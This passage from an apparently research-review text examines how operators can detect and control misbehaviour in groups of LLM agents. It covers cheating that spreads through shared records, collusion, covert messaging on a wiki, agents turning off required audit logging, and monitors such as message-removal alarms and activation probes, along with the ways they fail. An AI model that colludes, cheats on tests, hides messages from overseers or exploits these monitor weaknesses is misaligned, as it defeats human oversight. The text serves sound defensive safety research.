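An operator can look for spread by comparing agents that have been exposed to a behaviour with agents that haven't:

*d* = P(behaviour | a neighbour did it earlier) − P(behaviour | no neighbour did it earlier)

In Vaid's networks, *d* was 0.44 − 0.02 = 0.42. An overall cheating rate of 11% might look like ordinary error, but a large *d* suggests the rate could grow.

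To calculate *d*, the operator needs to know which agents read which work and when, and needs a way to recognise the behaviour. Matching copied text would not have been enough in Vaid's first experiment, because every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

A large *d* doesn't prove influence either, since neighbouring agents may behave alike because they have the same difficult task. An operator who controls the shared record could hide it from a random tenth of agents and compare them with the rest. If the two groups had the same mix of tasks, a lasting difference would be good evidence that the record was changing behaviour.

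Access logs can show that an agent read an entry, but not whether the entry influenced it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) counts a cross-agent read whenever an agent reads an entry that another agent wrote last. In one run, two agents working on separate problems both saved a result under the name "eighth_term", the second overwriting the first. The first agent read back 77, recognised that it was wrong and submitted its own answer, 52. This counted as a cross-agent read even though the agent did not use the value.

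*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) shows how easily a test for coordination can go wrong. Murtuza studied a small German wiki that thousands of agents had used as a message board. He counted pairs of edits made close together on the same page by different agents, then shuffled the agents' names many times to estimate how many such pairs would occur by chance.

The first result was highly significant but circular, because the program had already discarded every pair of edits by a single agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were therefore by different agents. After Murtuza corrected this, the test showed that edits close together tended to come from the same agent, not from different agents coordinating.

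Yet the agents were openly passing messages. A search for words they used, such as "relay" and "cohort", found likely messages in 4,320 edits, or 31.6% of the total. An earlier search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found 33 such edits. The timing of edits was a poor measure of coordination here, and reading a sample of the text revealed which words to search for.

*The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), an outside reconstruction of agents' coordination on a wiki, measures what a group writes about. Over five days of coordination, the share of new text about the agents' own environment, such as clocks and shutdowns, rose from 31.2% to 56.8%. Their tasks, as far as the agents described them, didn't call for this. The sentence classifier had a precision of only 0.60, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures. The amount of writing alone would have been a poor warning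 sign, because only six of the 1,205 additions in the preceding three weeks contained any coordination.

### Limits on totals and outcomes from outside

Some harm is visible only in totals across agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which three kinds of customer-service agents pass one problem back and forth for five turns, when one or two agents should have been enough. The account-management agents' own figures stay within their normal range. A limit on turns per customer problem would catch the loop, which separate monitors for each agent would miss.

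The same kind of limit would have exposed Flink's repeated requests, and counting attempts per original request would reveal a retry loop. Refunds also need a joint limit. If 40 agents may each approve $500 in refunds a day, together they can pay out $20,000 a day without any agent exceeding its allowance. But a total can't show whether the individual refunds were justified, and agents that cheat on a fixed number of tasks may not change any total.

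The operator needs an outcome measured outside the group to find out whether the work was good. Vaid recommends labelling code "accepted" only after it passes hidden tests. Those tests must be correct, and the agents must not be able to read or change them. A reviewer that learns from the shared record would be a weaker safeguard, because it could adopt the group's standard.

*Colosseum* (2026) measures outcomes by regret, the gap between the result a group reached and the best one available. It tests agents on tasks such as assigning software tickets and transferring hospital patients, where a program can score the possible assignments. Regret can reveal collusion through agents' actions even if their messages look harmless. A language model judges the messages separately. Regret can't be measured for a literature summary, because no program can calculate the best possible result.

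### Monitors that read the whole group

Individually harmless messages from several agents can together lead another agent to break a rule. For instance, one agent might report that audit logging is slowing a deployment, and another that the deadline is tonight. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) tests a method for finding such combinations.

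The method measures how strongly the deciding model favours the forbidden action, *h*, with different messages removed. Here *M* is the full set of messages:

necessity of message *i* = *h*(*M*) − *h*(*M* without *i*)

sufficiency of message *i* = *h*(only *i*) − *h*(no messages)

| How messages A and B support the action | Necessity of A | Sufficiency of A |
|---|---|---|
| A alone is enough and B is irrelevant | High | High |
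| Both are needed | High | None |
| Either is enough | None | High |

The last row shows why checking messages one at a time can fail. Removing only A or only B changes nothing because the other remains, so the method also tests combinations.

In one experiment, agents wrote their own messages before configuring a software deployment. A rule required audit logging to stay on, but they turned it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. Chidichimo reran 485 of those decisions with the selected messages removed, and violations fell from 98% to 9%. The share of correct decisions about whether to deploy rose from 20% to 79%.

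The method can also raise an alarm before the agent acts. Chidichimo set the threshold on neutral runs and applied it to runs with incentives or pressure to break the rule:

| Monitor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Chidichimo's alarm | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 4 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The alarm has an advantage over the other two because it uses the deciding model's own probabilities, which most commercial services don't provide. The alarm also requires the operator to name the forbidden action in advance. GPT-6 Astra did much better when asked to explain violations after they occurred, identifying exactly the planted messages in 2,516 of 2,520 conversations.

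Removing messages can also spoil good decisions. In recorded games of Among Us, where players try to identify hidden impostors, it reduced correct votes against a particular impostor from 92% to 54%. The method shows what supports a decision, but someone still has to judge whether the decision is wrong.

Other monitors look inside the models for signs of a secret plan. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) tests a monitor that reads each agent's activations and combines the scores across the group. The monitor separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly in the main tests. However, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that every colluding agent had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so the monitor could have succeeded by detecting the instruction.

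Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused it. The published method could not distinguish these agents from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman's best monitor scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing. A monitor trained on agents' free choices scored higher, at 0.73, and caught 45% of attempts before the group voted, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

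Reading the public conversation can also miss collusion, because in 57% of attempts none of the colluders argued for their secret choice before the vote. A simple rule that checked the votes for that choice had an AUROC of 0.990, but by then the group had decided.

Before anything goes wrong, an operator can also test how easily a group of agents can be swayed. Magistrali and Shani found that alerts which a lone agent judged almost identically could lead to very different decisions in a group under pressure. The group's behaviour before an attack helped predict its response, and the same calibration worked for groups of 24 and 48 agents. The test does not show whether somebody is swaying the group now.

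### Proposals without tests

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proposes a formal way to assess whether several agents act like a single agent with its own goal. It suggests applying this to groups of language models, including models that debate each other under human oversight and might collude. This could help when a group pursues a shared goal, but a retry loop or a misread zero involves no such goal.

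*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that belong to different organisations. If they all use one platform, its operator could monitor which agents interact. In open environments, no such operator exists, and each organisation has only its own part of the record. The proposed alternatives, such as pooling partial data that organisations volunteer, are at an early stage, and nobody has settled who would run them.
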